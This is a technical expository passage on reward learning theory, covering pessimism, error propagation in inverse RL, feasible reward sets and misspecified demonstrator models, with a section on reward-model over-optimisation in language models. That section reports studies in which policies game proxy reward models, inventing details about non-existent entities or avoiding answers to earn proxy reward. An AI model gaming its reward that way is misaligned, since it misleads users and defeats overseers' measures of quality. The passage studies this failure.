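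Pessimism achieves this by lowering the reward estimates where data are scarce, by enough that the learned reward r̂ rarely exceeds the true reward r. If r̂ is nowhere above r, it can't overvalue any policy, so the second part of the loss disappears. The remaining part, the undervaluation of π⋆, is at most H × C(π⋆) × the average reward error in the data, regardless of the chosen policy's coverage.

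Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, state the result for inverse reinforcement learning as their Proposition 3.3. It has two conditions:

- Some reference policy π, whose own policy loss is at most ν, has nearly the same value under both rewards. At every time step, the value still to come differs by at most α on average over the states that π visits.
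- The learned reward is at most the true reward for every state, action and time step.

If π̂ falls short of the best learned return by at most η, its policy loss is at most α + η + 2ν. The proof compares true and learned returns in a chain:

J(π⋆) ≤ J(π) + ν ≤ Ĵ(π) + α + ν ≤ Ĵ(π̂) + η + α + ν ≤ J(π̂) + η + α + ν.

This derivation uses ν only once, so its bound is slightly tighter than the published one. The reference policy can be the demonstrator's, so the learner needs accurate values only along the demonstrator's path.

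The last step of the chain, Ĵ(π̂) ≤ J(π̂), needs the second condition. The junction example shows what can happen without it. A learned reward of 1 for the garden and 3.2 for the cave gives the road policy exactly its true return, so α, η and ν are all zero, and the proposition would guarantee no loss if the second condition held. But the robot tries the cliff path and loses 0.4, because the cave estimate is above the true value of 2. Any estimate of 2 or less would have kept it on the road. An estimate of 2.5 would also have kept it there, so violating the condition removes the guarantee but doesn't always cause a loss.

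Because the true reward is unknown, Zhao and colleagues enforce the condition statistically. Their algorithm estimates the transition probabilities and the demonstrator's policy from the data, computes a reward from them, and subtracts a penalty. The penalty shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits to a state-action pair, and for pairs with no visits it is proportional to the horizon. With high probability, it exceeds the estimation error for all state-action pairs at once. The algorithm assumes that the data cover the reference policy only on average, so the ratio of visits may be large for a few pairs. If the reference is the demonstrator's policy and the data are the demonstrator's own trajectories, this average ratio is at most 1.

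The penalty cannot correct for choosing the wrong feasible reward. The guarantee from Zhao and colleagues covers errors due to scarce data, but it holds only between each feasible reward and its own estimate. At the junction, a cave reward of 2.9 is feasible although the true one is 2. If the cliff path later starts to work one time in four, a learner that chose 2.9 takes that path and loses 0.25.

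### What pessimism costs

A penalty large enough to cancel every overestimate also lowers correct estimates. In the two-region example, the learner might have 100,000 recorded steps and subtract 10/√N from the estimated reward of a region with N visits. The rare region has 100 visits and a penalty of 1, which lowers its estimate from 1 to 0. The ordinary region has 99,900 visits and a penalty of about 0.03. The learner now follows the best policy, which is to stay in the ordinary region.

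But if the rare region really is worth 1, alternating earns 0.7 per step, and the cautious learner loses 0.3 per step by not alternating. Its data look the same in both cases. With a hundred times as many steps, the penalty in the rare region would fall to 0.1 and the learner would start to alternate.

Pessimism therefore works best when the demonstrator is already close to optimal. It helps little when the aim is to improve on a mediocre demonstrator, because the better policy is likely to visit states that the data rarely contain. The penalties also add up, even along well-covered paths. If the original estimate can be too low by as much as the penalty b, subtracting b can leave it 2b below the truth. Ren and Xie prove that a pessimistic algorithm can still depend on C(π⋆) alone when the data give only one overall score per trajectory, or only a comparison between two trajectories, instead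 of a reward at each step.

### Rewards learned from comparisons in language models

Researchers have measured these effects in detail in language models, whose rewards usually come from comparisons. A person, or a model in their place, judges which of two responses to a prompt is better. A reward model then learns scores that tend to be higher for the preferred response. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a single-step decision problem, in which the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action. With H = 1, the change of measure and the argument for pessimism apply unchanged, but the experiments provide no evidence about long horizons. The paper bounds policy loss using the squared error in the scores, after removing any error common to all responses to the same prompt, because that error doesn't affect which response is chosen.

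The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This can't make any response more than n times as likely as before, so the coverage coefficient relative to the initial model is at most n, and the average error can grow by at most a factor of n. Researchers usually report the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) from the initial model, which is the average of ln(q/μ) over the new policy's responses, so it is at most ln C. Choosing the best of 256 responses gives a KL of about 4.5.

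In 2022, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's comparisons and optimised a language model against each proxy. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the initial one. The gain in gold score was close to d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which keeps the answer the proxy scores highest out of n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

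Their calculation shows that independent normal noise can't explain the fall. They attribute it mainly to responses outside the range of the training data. For example, longer answers may always be better within that range, so the proxy learns to reward length, and optimisation then makes answers longer than is useful.

More data of the same kind may not solve this. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model too simple to represent human preferences exactly must trade accuracy on some responses for accuracy on others. Training makes it as accurate as possible on the initial model's responses, which generally doesn't make it as accurate as possible on a later policy's responses, even with unlimited data. They therefore retrain the reward model, weighting each old comparison by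 how much more likely the current policy is than the initial model to produce its two responses. On a summarisation task with a model of 1 billion parameters, three rounds of this raised the win rate against reference summaries from 62.9 to 73.6 per cent, as judged by a gold model.

The weighting probably accounts for only part of the improvement. To keep the weights from varying wildly, Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. They also changed the penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, so that the reference moves along with the policy. In a separate single run, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and the full method reached 71.7 per cent.

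Updating a learned reward with fresh data can help, but the benefit may not last. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy learned to predict an expert model's numerical scores and was updated during training. Each update restored the proxy's agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised each new version within 200 training steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was more resistant to over-optimisation.

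How far optimisation can usefully go depends on M, the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues model true rewards as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ and show that the gain is at most σ√(2 min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)}), where p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Raising the KL far beyond ln(pM) therefore brings no further guaranteed gain and risks over-optimisation. The limit also grows slowly with more data. For p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

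They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, choosing the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. A curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the results support slow growth more strongly than the exact formula.

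Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of the apparent improvement is real. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters against proxies of similar size, and defined true quality, or gold reward, as the average score of two 8-billion-parameter reward models. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 41 to 66 per cent of the gain in proxy reward was not matched by a gain in gold reward, depending on the pairing of policy and proxy. Gold reward levelled off instead of falling, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a KL penalty that Gao and colleagues left out of most of their runs. Better proxies reduced the unmatched share of the gain. With best-of-64 sampling, it was 42 per cent for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs, 25 per cent for 20,000 and 17 per cent for 80,000.

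The policies developed habits that matched the errors of the proxy they were trained against. Neither proxy could check facts, but the one built on the Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details. Policies trained against it invented details about non-existent studies, towns or companies in 97 to 100 per cent of tests, up from 83 and 95 per cent before training. The proxy built on Llama gave higher scores to answers that seemed diligent, and policies trained against it tended to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving one. They left 67 and 98 per cent of factual questions unanswered, up from 10 and 21 per cent.

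One large error had no such effect. Both proxies scored answers that repeated a user's mistaken suggestion about as highly as other answers, although the gold reward scored them 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. Training didn't make the policies noticeably more likely to agree with the user, since agreeing earned no extra proxy reward.

Experiments with pessimism have had mixed results. Wang and colleagues rewarded each response with the lower of two proxies' scores. The responses grew longer, and their win rate against the initial model's responses fell to 61.4 per cent, from 66.6 per cent with a single proxy. Taking the minimum helps only where the proxies disagree, so it can't remove an overestimate they share.

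Barla and colleagues had more success with models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, although the policy's probabilities imply one. The baseline's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply. Their method trains several copies of the model on separate parts of the data and gives a response high probability only if every copy does. With two or three copies, its win rate rose and then held steady. It peaked at 76.1 per cent on a Llama model and 87.2 per cent on a Mistral model, compared with 70.7 and 82.8 per cent for the better of two other pessimistic methods.

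The theory doesn't fully explain this success. The proof requires enough copies for the lowest estimate to fall below the truth almost everywhere, which means 35 copies even for a toy problem with 10 prompts, 10 responses and a failure probability of 5 per cent. If each copy is independently as likely to be too high as too low, the lowest of three is still too high one time in eight. But adding copies leaves less data for each, and Barla and colleagues saw performance decline on two of the models when they added more.

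## How do errors about behaviour become errors in the reward?

We assume for now that the demonstrator is optimal. A learner with limited data can still be wrong about which actions the demonstrator takes and where each action leads, but these are the only sources of error. A formula for all the rewards that fit a given behaviour shows how far each mistake can move the inferred reward.

### A formula for every reward that fits

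Over H steps, a reward is feasible exactly when it has the form

rₕ(s, a) = Vₕ(s) − Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₕ₊₁(s′) − Aₕ(s, a) × 1[the demonstrator never takes a in s at step h].

The factor 1[…] is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Vₕ(s) can be any number for each state and step, except that it is zero after the last step, and Aₕ(s, a) can be any number that isn't negative. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, derived the formula for discounted tasks, and Lindner and colleagues adapted it to a fixed number of steps. (Their version has a plus sign before the sum, which is a misprint.)

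We can see why the formula works by moving the sum to the left-hand side, which then becomes the action's Q-value. Every action the demonstrator takes has a Q-value of Vₕ(s), and every other action's Q-value is lower by Aₕ(s, a). No action has a higher Q-value than the demonstrator's, so the demonstrator is optimal. Conversely, any feasible reward fits the formula if V is the demonstrator's value function and A is the amount by which each untaken action's Q-value is below V.

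The robot's value at the junction is 2 at the first step. At the second step, its value is 2 in the garden, 4 in the cave and 1 at the junction. The formula gives a reward of 2 − 2 = 0 for taking the road and 2 − (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1) − A = 0.4 − A for trying the cliff path. The true reward for this step is 0, so A is 0.4, which is the value the robot loses by trying the path.

The value terms don't favour any policy. They cancel from one step to the next when summed along a path, leaving only the value of the starting state, which is the same for every policy. A policy's return is therefore that starting value minus its expected penalties.

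If a learner sets V to zero and A to 1 everywhere, the reward is 0 for the demonstrator's actions and −1 for all others. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) use this example in *Offline Inverse RL* to show that some reward always fits the observed actions. This reward doesn't depend on the transition probabilities, so errors about them can't affect it. But it only rewards copying the demonstrator, so it transfers no better than a cloned policy. A reward that is useful in a new environment has to reflect what the outcomes are worth, and errors about the transitions enter through the part of the formula that does this.

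### From estimates to reward error

Suppose the learner has estimates P̂ of the transition probabilities and π̂ᴱ of the demonstrator's policy πᴱ. Take a feasible reward r, keep its V and A, and put the estimates into the formula. The result, r̂, is feasible for the estimated problem. Subtracting one formula from the other cancels Vₕ(s) and leaves one term for each kind of mistake. With rewards that are never negative, this gives the error-propagation theorem of Lindner and colleagues:

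|rₕ(s, a) − r̂ₕ(s, a)| ≤ Aₕ(s, a) × |πᴱₕ(a | s) − π̂ᴱₕ(a | s)| + Σ Vₕ₊₁(s′) × |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|.

The first term multiplies the error about the policy by how much worse the action is than the demonstrator's. The second multiplies the error about the transitions by the value of the states they lead to. In general, the policy factor is 1 if exactly one of the two policies ever takes the action, and 0 otherwise. The bound states this factor as a difference between probabilities, but the proof supports that form only for a demonstrator who never randomises.

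Suppose the learner tries the cliff path five times and slides back every time, which happens with probability 0.33, and concludes that the path never works. It then computes a reward of 2 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for trying the path, instead of 0. The theorem's bound on this error is 0.2 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.0. The actual error is smaller because the learner underestimates the chance of reaching the cave and overestimates the chance of sliding back, so the two parts have opposite signs and partly cancel. The 2021 version of the theorem takes the absolute value only after summing, which gives exactly 0.6.

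This reward does no harm as long as the robot plans with the same wrong estimate. The robot then values the cliff path at 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 and takes the road. With the correct odds, it values the path at 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, so it tries the path and loses 0.4. The inferred reward had compensated for the error in the transition estimate, so correcting only the estimate made the policy worse.

The theorem guarantees only that the estimated set contains some reward close to the true one. In this example, the set contains both the true reward and a reward of zero everywhere. The algorithm's selection rule determines which of these it returns. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues still considered it an open question how a guarantee for the whole set carries over to the one reward an algorithm selects.

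To give a guarantee for a new environment, the 2021 paper has to assume that every reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour in the old environment also explains what the demonstrator would do in the new one. The bridge example violates this assumption, because a garden reward of 1 and a cave reward of 0 explain the old choice of the road but not the new choice of the bridge.

### Why the horizon enters twice

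Both multipliers in the theorem are differences or sums of future rewards. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, either multiplier can be about as large as the number of steps left. The same error in a transition probability can therefore shift the reward far more at the start of a long task than near the end.

The bound reflects errors that can actually occur. In a construction by Metelli and colleagues, every action leads with equal probability to one of two states, where the agent stays for the remaining steps. One state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other −1. Suppose one action that the demonstrator never takes instead leads to the bad state with probability 0.501. With 100 steps left, this lowers the action's expected future reward by 0.2. Its immediate reward can therefore be up to 0.2 higher than the demonstrated action's without contradicting the demonstrator's choice. In the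 original environment, it can't be any higher. A learner that mistakes the original environment for the changed one may accept a reward that is 0.1 away from the nearest feasible one, even though its estimated probabilities are off by only 0.001.

If the errors in the transition probabilities for an action add up to τ, the reward error can be about Hτ. Optimising the reward adds a second factor of the horizon H, since a reward error of ε can cause a policy loss of up to 2Hε. The bound on the policy loss is then about 2H²τ.

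A variant of the earlier machine example shows the loss growing in this way. Both modes earn 1 per step for 100 steps, so the demonstrator always uses careful mode to avoid fast mode's 1 in 10,000 chance per step of a permanent breakdown. A learner that puts this risk at 3 in 10,000 could explain the demonstrator's caution even if fast mode paid a small bonus. Suppose it infers that the bonus at each step is 0.0002 times the number of steps left after it, which is 0.0198 at the first step and zero at the last. Careful mode is still the better choice under the risk the learner believes, but under the true risk the inferred reward favours fast mode at every step but the last. A robot that uses fast mode at those steps loses 0.49 in expected true reward. With 200 steps and the same estimates, the largest reward error doubles to 0.0398, but the loss quadruples to 1.98.

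### Comparing whole sets of rewards

Because the data never determine a single reward, Metelli and colleagues compare the whole true feasible set with the whole estimated one, using the Hausdorff distance. This is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other, measured by uniform reward error. Distances must be measured in both directions, because measuring only from the true set to the estimated one would give a perfect score to a learner that returned every possible reward. Lindner and colleagues liken the two directions to recall and precision.

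For rewards between −1 and 1, the Hausdorff distance is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and steps, of

(H − h + 1) × (policy mismatch + Σ |P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)|).

The policy mismatch is 1 if only one of the demonstrator and the estimated policy ever takes the action, and 0 otherwise. The bound is at most 2ρ, so the feasible set moves at most in proportion to the error in the estimates. This property is called Lipschitz continuity.

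The proof again puts the estimates into the formula. The resulting reward r̃ may fall outside the allowed range. In one ten-step example with badly wrong transitions, a reward of 1 turns into 10. If e is the largest change in any reward, dividing all of r̃ by 1 + e brings it back into range without changing which policy is best. The distance from the original reward is then

|r − r̃/(1 + e)| ≤ (|r − r̃| + e|r|)/(1 + e) ≤ 2e/(1 + e),

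and e is at most ρ whenever the bound is below 1.

Two feasible sets can never be more than 1 apart, because a reward of zero everywhere is feasible for any demonstrator and every reward between −1 and 1 is within 1 of it. A bound above 1 therefore adds no information, and the theorem helps only when ρ is below 1. For that, the learner must know exactly which actions the demonstrator ever takes, in every state and at every step. The transition errors must also add up to less than 1 divided by the number of steps left, which is 0.01 at the start of a 100-step task.

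Demonstrations alone can't meet these conditions, however many there are. The feasible set depends on where the untaken actions lead, as Lazzati and colleagues point out, and a demonstrator who always takes the road never reveals how often the cliff path works. They propose to require optimality only in the states that the demonstrator reaches. We then don't need to know what the demonstrator would do elsewhere, but we still need to know where the untaken actions lead. Their algorithms therefore estimate two sets that can be estimated from the data, one that contains only feasible rewards and a larger one that contains every feasible reward.

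### Whether an action is ever taken, and not how often

An optimal demonstrator takes an action only if no other action is better, so if it takes two different actions in the same state, they must be equally good. How often it takes each one gives no further information about the reward.

Suppose the cave were worth 3, so that the road and the cliff path tied at the first step. An optimal demonstrator might then take the cliff path one time in ten. If the learner knows the odds and the other rewards, a single trip by the cliff path proves that the cave is worth exactly 3. If the learner saw only trips by road, the cave could be worth anything up to 3. Seeing the demonstrator take the cliff path nine times in ten would reveal no more about the cave's value than seeing it one time in ten.

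A learner that misses the rare trip still has the true reward in its estimated set, along with many wrong ones. Identifying one action that the demonstrator takes in each state is enough to keep the true reward in the set, as the 2021 paper notes, but ruling out the wrong rewards requires identifying every action the demonstrator takes. Metelli and colleagues show that overlooking one action, however rarely the demonstrator takes it, can put the estimated and true sets 1 apart, the maximum distance. No fixed number of observations can guarantee against this unless the learner knows a minimum frequency for each action the demonstrator uses.

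These inferences hold only if the demonstrator is strictly optimal. If the demonstrator tried the cliff path once by mistake, the learner would conclude that there was a tie and change its estimate for the cave from at most 3 to exactly 3. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes every action some of the time, so the learner has to infer the reward from the frequency of each action.

### Restrictions that break continuity

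The Lipschitz result holds when the reward can take a different value for every state, action and step. Many algorithms restrict the reward, and Metelli and colleagues give three examples in which a common restriction makes the feasible set change discontinuously.

In the first example, rewards depend on the state but not on the action. The agent makes one choice and then lands in a good state, worth 1, or a bad state, worth −1. The first action leads to the good state with probability 1/2 + τ/4 and the second with probability 1/2. The demonstrator takes the first, so the good state must be worth at least as much as the bad one. Suppose the learner estimates the first action's probability of reaching the good state as 1/2 − τ/4. The absolute errors for the two outcomes add up to τ. Under this estimate, the demonstrator chose the action more likely to lead to the bad state, which implies that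 the bad state is worth at least as much as the good one. The closest the learner can then come to the true values of 1 and −1 is to rate both states 0, which is an error of 1 however small τ is.

With τ = 0.04, the two actions have probabilities 0.51 and 0.49. Even after observing 1,000 choices between them, the learner has about a one in four chance of estimating the first action's probability as below one half.

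If the reward could also depend on the action, the learner could leave the two states at their true values and assume that the reward for the first action is τ/2 higher than for the second. It could do this by raising the first action's reward by τ/4 and lowering the second's by the same amount, so no reward would be off by more than 0.01. With state-only rewards, the learner can explain the choice only by which state is worth more.

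The second example requires the reward to be the same at every step. The demonstrator acts for two steps, starting in a state where one action gives slightly more reward and the other is slightly more likely to keep the agent there. It first takes the action that is more likely to keep it there, then takes the one that gives more reward on the last step. These choices make sense if the starting state is worth more than the other state. If a small error makes the learner reverse which action is more likely to keep the agent there, it must conclude that the other state is worth at least as much. The feasible sets are then at least 1/4 apart, again no matter how small the error is. A reward that could change between steps would avoid this jump, because a small extra reward at the first step would explain the choice.

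The third restriction is a fixed margin: every action that the demonstrator doesn't take must be worse by at least a set amount. Suppose the demonstrator's action leads to a good state with probability 0.51, compared with 0.50 for the alternative, and the agent then spends 100 steps in the good state at 1 per step or in the bad state at −1. The difference in future reward is at most 2. The immediate rewards can add another 2, so a margin of 4 is just possible. If the learner estimates both probabilities at 0.50, the future rewards cancel and the largest possible margin is 2. No reward qualifies, and the estimated set is empty. (The published example puts the estimate below one half, where swapping the values of the two states would restore the margin.)

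Metelli and colleagues argue that under such restrictions a learner can't efficiently recover the feasible set by estimating the transitions. They add that this is a limitation of the approach and doesn't make state-only rewards unlearnable in general.

The first two jumps also require a near tie. If the demonstrator's action led to the good state 80 per cent of the time, any estimate above 50 per cent would imply that the same state is better, and the state-only feasible set wouldn't change. Real tasks contain both clear choices and near ties, and the examples don't show how common each is.

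In the first example, a learner might infer the rewards of the two states in reverse, as −1 and 1. In the original environment it would then choose the second action and lose only 0.02, because the two actions are almost equally good. In a new environment where one action always leads to the good state and the other always leads to the bad one, the same reward would make it lose 2, the full difference between the best and worst outcomes.

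These results are also hard to apply when the state space is large. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) report in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* that no earlier algorithm for estimating the whole feasible set could handle such problems.

A learner can at least detect a near tie. If its data are compatible with probabilities on both sides of one half, it can apply the idea of Lazzati and colleagues and find two sets of rewards, those that fit every plausible probability and those that fit at least one. Among state-only rewards, the first set contains only those that rate the two states equally, while the second contains them all. The learner would then know that the demonstrator's choice hasn't revealed which state is better, and that it needs more trials of the first action.

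## What if the demonstrator does not act as assumed?

Real demonstrators aren't optimal, so a learner needs another assumption about how they act, usually that they are Boltzmann-rational. If that assumption is wrong, the learner can infer the wrong reward even when its data describe the demonstrator's behaviour exactly.

Suppose a person chooses between a snack one step away, worth 1, and a meal ten steps away, worth 3. The true discount factor is 0.98, so at the start the snack is worth 0.98 and the meal 2.45. But the person is short-sighted and uses a discount factor of 0.8, which makes the snack seem worth 0.80 and the meal only 0.32. With β = 1, the person takes the snack 62 per cent of the time. A learner that is given the snack's reward but assumes a discount factor of 0.98 infers from these choices that the meal's reward is only 0.61. It therefore takes the snack and loses 1.47.

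### Why more data does not remove the error

A typical 95 per cent confidence interval for the meal's reward would run from 0.12 to 1.11 after 100 choices, and from 0.57 to 0.66 after 10,000. More data make the learner surer of 0.61, because its model predicts the person's behaviour best at that value. Under the same model, someone who valued the meal at 3 would take the snack only 19 per cent of the time.

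Villin and colleagues prove a bound that includes both kinds of error. One term shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, and the other is the demonstrator's own policy loss, which more data cannot remove. Their proof assumes that a single reward close to the true one explains the demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. The short-sighted person violates this assumption, because if the meal were five steps away instead of ten, the learner would infer that it was worth 1.29 instead of 0.61. A learner that saw both situations could at least notice that its model was wrong.

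### A nearly correct model can give the wrong reward

Hong and colleagues asked whether a small error in the demonstrator model guarantees a small error in the reward. They describe the reward by a list of numbers θ, such as the weights of different features. The demonstrator's true policy is πᴱ(a | s; θ), and the learner's model of it is πᴹ(a | s; θ). From n recorded choices, the learner picks the maximum-likelihood estimate θ̂, which minimises

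−(1/n) Σ ln πᴹ(aₜ | sₜ; θ).

They assume that the correct model would recover the true parameters θ⋆ exactly from the same data. This excludes both sampling error and the problem that many rewards fit the same behaviour.

The KL divergence measures the model's error in each state as the average of ln(πᴱ/πᴹ) over the demonstrator's actions. The worst-case divergence is the largest value over all states and all possible rewards. The average divergence, D, covers only the true reward and the states that the demonstrator visits.

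Their first theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any model and any dataset, there is a demonstrator whose worst-case divergence from the model is as small as we like, but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. The squared distance is at least a quarter of the largest possible squared distance between two parameter values. (The published theorem has a half, which is impossible when θ̂ lies in the middle of a one-dimensional range.)

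The proof constructs this demonstrator by changing the learner's own model for a single reward, θ⋆, chosen far from θ̂. Under θ⋆, the demonstrator is much more likely to act within a tiny interval around each recorded action. A learner with the correct model would therefore infer θ⋆ from the data. The actual learner still infers θ̂ because its model lacks these spikes in probability. The divergence can be arbitrarily small because the intervals can be arbitrarily narrow.

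In a one-state example, actions lie between 0 and 1, and people with θ near 0 prefer low actions while people with θ near 1 prefer high ones. The only recorded action is 0.99, so the learner infers a θ close to 1. But the demonstrator's θ is near 0, and a quirk makes them a billion times more likely to choose actions within a tiny interval around 0.99 than the learner's model assumes. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the divergence between the demonstrator's actual behavior and the model is only about 0.01.

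This demonstrator's actions fall in the interval about 6 times in 10,000, so thousands of ordinary actions from the same person would lead the learner to a θ near 0. Hong and colleagues similarly point out that the construction places the bias exactly at the recorded actions, which may not represent what the demonstrator usually does. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every dataset, but a dataset like the one in the construction is very unlikely.

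### When the error is bounded

Their second theorem assumes strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against θ, curves downward everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c, for some c > 0. So if raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The spiked demonstrator violates this condition because its behaviour jumps at a single value of θ.

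Ordinary tasks can also violate this condition. In a 3 × 3 grid that Hong and colleagues describe, moving up is the best action when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. The condition also fails in any state where the choice of action gives no information about the reward, because the curve there is flat. But the proof needs only enough curvature on average over the data.

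Let L(θ) be the average of −ln πᴹ(a | s; θ) over everything the demonstrator does. Then

(c/2) ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² ≤ L(θ⋆) − L(θ̂) ≤ D.

The first inequality follows from the curvature, because L has its minimum at θ̂. For the second, note that no model can have a lower average than the true action probabilities. L(θ⋆) exceeds that minimum by exactly D, and L(θ̂) can't be below it. Hence

‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖² ≤ (2/c) × D.

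Hong and colleagues state this bound for the expected squared error over datasets. They also assume that the demonstrator's true policy is strongly log-concave, although this shorter argument needs the condition only for the model.

For the snack and the meal, D is 0.45 and c is about 0.10 between the inferred and the true reward. The bound on the error in the meal's reward is 2.98, and the actual error is 2.39.

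### From parameter error to policy loss

Suppose the reward is linear, r(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), where the feature vector φ has length at most 1. The reward error for any state and action is then at most ‖θ̂ − θ⋆‖. With D = 0.01 and c = 1, this is at most √0.02, or about 0.14. For γ = 0.99, the 2ε/(1−γ) bound limits the policy loss to about 28, compared with a largest possible return of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

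This calculation combines two results. Hong and colleagues stop at the parameter error because the learner may have to act in an unknown environment. But the 2ε/(1−γ) bound holds for any transition probabilities, so the combined guarantee still holds if the environment changes, though the loss it allows is large.

A divergence of 0.01 is small. With two possible actions, it corresponds to a model that assigns a probability of 57 per cent to an action the demonstrator takes half the time. Guaranteeing a loss below 1 would require a divergence 800 times smaller, or a predicted probability of 50.25 per cent. The choice of c = 1 is also generous. In a one-step task with a single feature and β = 1, c can't exceed the variance of that feature over the predicted actions, which is at most 1 and close to 0 when the demonstrator's choice is predictable. With c = 0.1, the loss bound rises to 89.

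### False beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two common biases. The first is a false belief about the environment. Let Δ be the largest total difference, for any state and action, between the transition probabilities that the demonstrator believes in and those in the learner's model. With |A| actions and rewards no larger than R in size,

D ≤ 2|A|RΔ / (1−γ)².

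The second is short-sightedness. If the demonstrator discounts by γᴱ and the learner assumes γᴹ,

D ≤ 2|A|R |γᴹ − γᴱ| / ((1−γᴹ)(1−γᴱ)).

Both bounds go to zero as the bias goes to zero, but the factors of 1/(1−γ) make them very loose. In the snack and meal example, the second bound is 540, while the actual divergence is 0.45. For a false belief, combining the first bound with the stability theorem and the policy-loss bound gives a bound on the loss proportional to √Δ/(1−γ)², so doubling the effective horizon quadruples the bound.

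We can tighten the bound by measuring how much the bias varies between actions. For Boltzmann-rational choices with β = 1, if the Q-value errors in a state differ by at most w between actions, Hoeffding's lemma limits the divergence there to w²/8. The short-sighted person undervalues the snack by 0.18 and the meal by 2.13, so w is 1.95 and the bound is 0.47. For small biases, the quadratic bound also makes the bound on the parameter error fall in proportion to the bias instead of its square root.

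### Tests with simulated and human demonstrators

Hong and colleagues tested how reward error grows with divergence, first in three 8 × 4 grids. The demonstrator could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or cross a field with lava to reach a goal worth 3. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The learner inferred the goal's reward, assuming a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with correct beliefs. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated the chance of slipping, which drew them towards the goal, or were short-sighted, which drew them towards the waypoint. In both cases the reward error rose less than proportionally with the divergence.

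The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Some simulated demonstrators misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft sideways, and others hadn't finished learning the game.

To test real behaviour, the experimenters collected trajectories from ten people and trained a single cloned policy on all of them. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad wasn't in the middle. The experimenters then mixed the cloned policy with a near-optimal one in different proportions to produce increasingly accurate demonstrator models. The reward error fell as the cloned policy's share of the mixture rose.

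This is encouraging, but the test was easy in two ways. The learner had to infer only one number, and each new model moved directly towards the correct model, whereas a researcher who corrects one bias may leave another in place or make it worse. The experiments also measured only reward error, not policy loss.

### The pessimistic reading

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild errors in the demonstrator model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They measure the distance between two rewards by how differently the rewards rank policies. The distance is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are opposite and about 0.5 if the rewards are unrelated. If the learner assumes a discount factor that is even slightly wrong, the usual demonstrator models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5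 between the learned reward and the true one.

Their explanation uses a traveller who can go straight to a destination or stop on the way. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.99. We can change any reward by adding 0.99x for arriving at the stop and subtracting x for leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.99 the two changes cancel, so the learner can't distinguish the new reward from the old one. With γ = 0.98 they leave a difference of 0.01x in favour of stopping. If x is 100, stopping gains 1, and a large enough x can reverse any preference for the direct route.

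A similar problem arises with transition probabilities when the reward depends on where the agent lands. Suppose a demonstrator moves on slippery ground, where a step to the right lands straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so we can't tell from the demonstrator's behaviour which reward it has. On firm ground, where every step goes straight, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

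Skalse and Abate also show that no continuous demonstrator model, including the Boltzmann-rational one, can guarantee a small distance between the learned and true rewards when the observed policy is slightly wrong. A very small reward and its negative lead to almost the same near-random behaviour, although they rank all policies in opposite orders. Requiring the reward to have a fixed size doesn't help, because most of that size can come from parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour.

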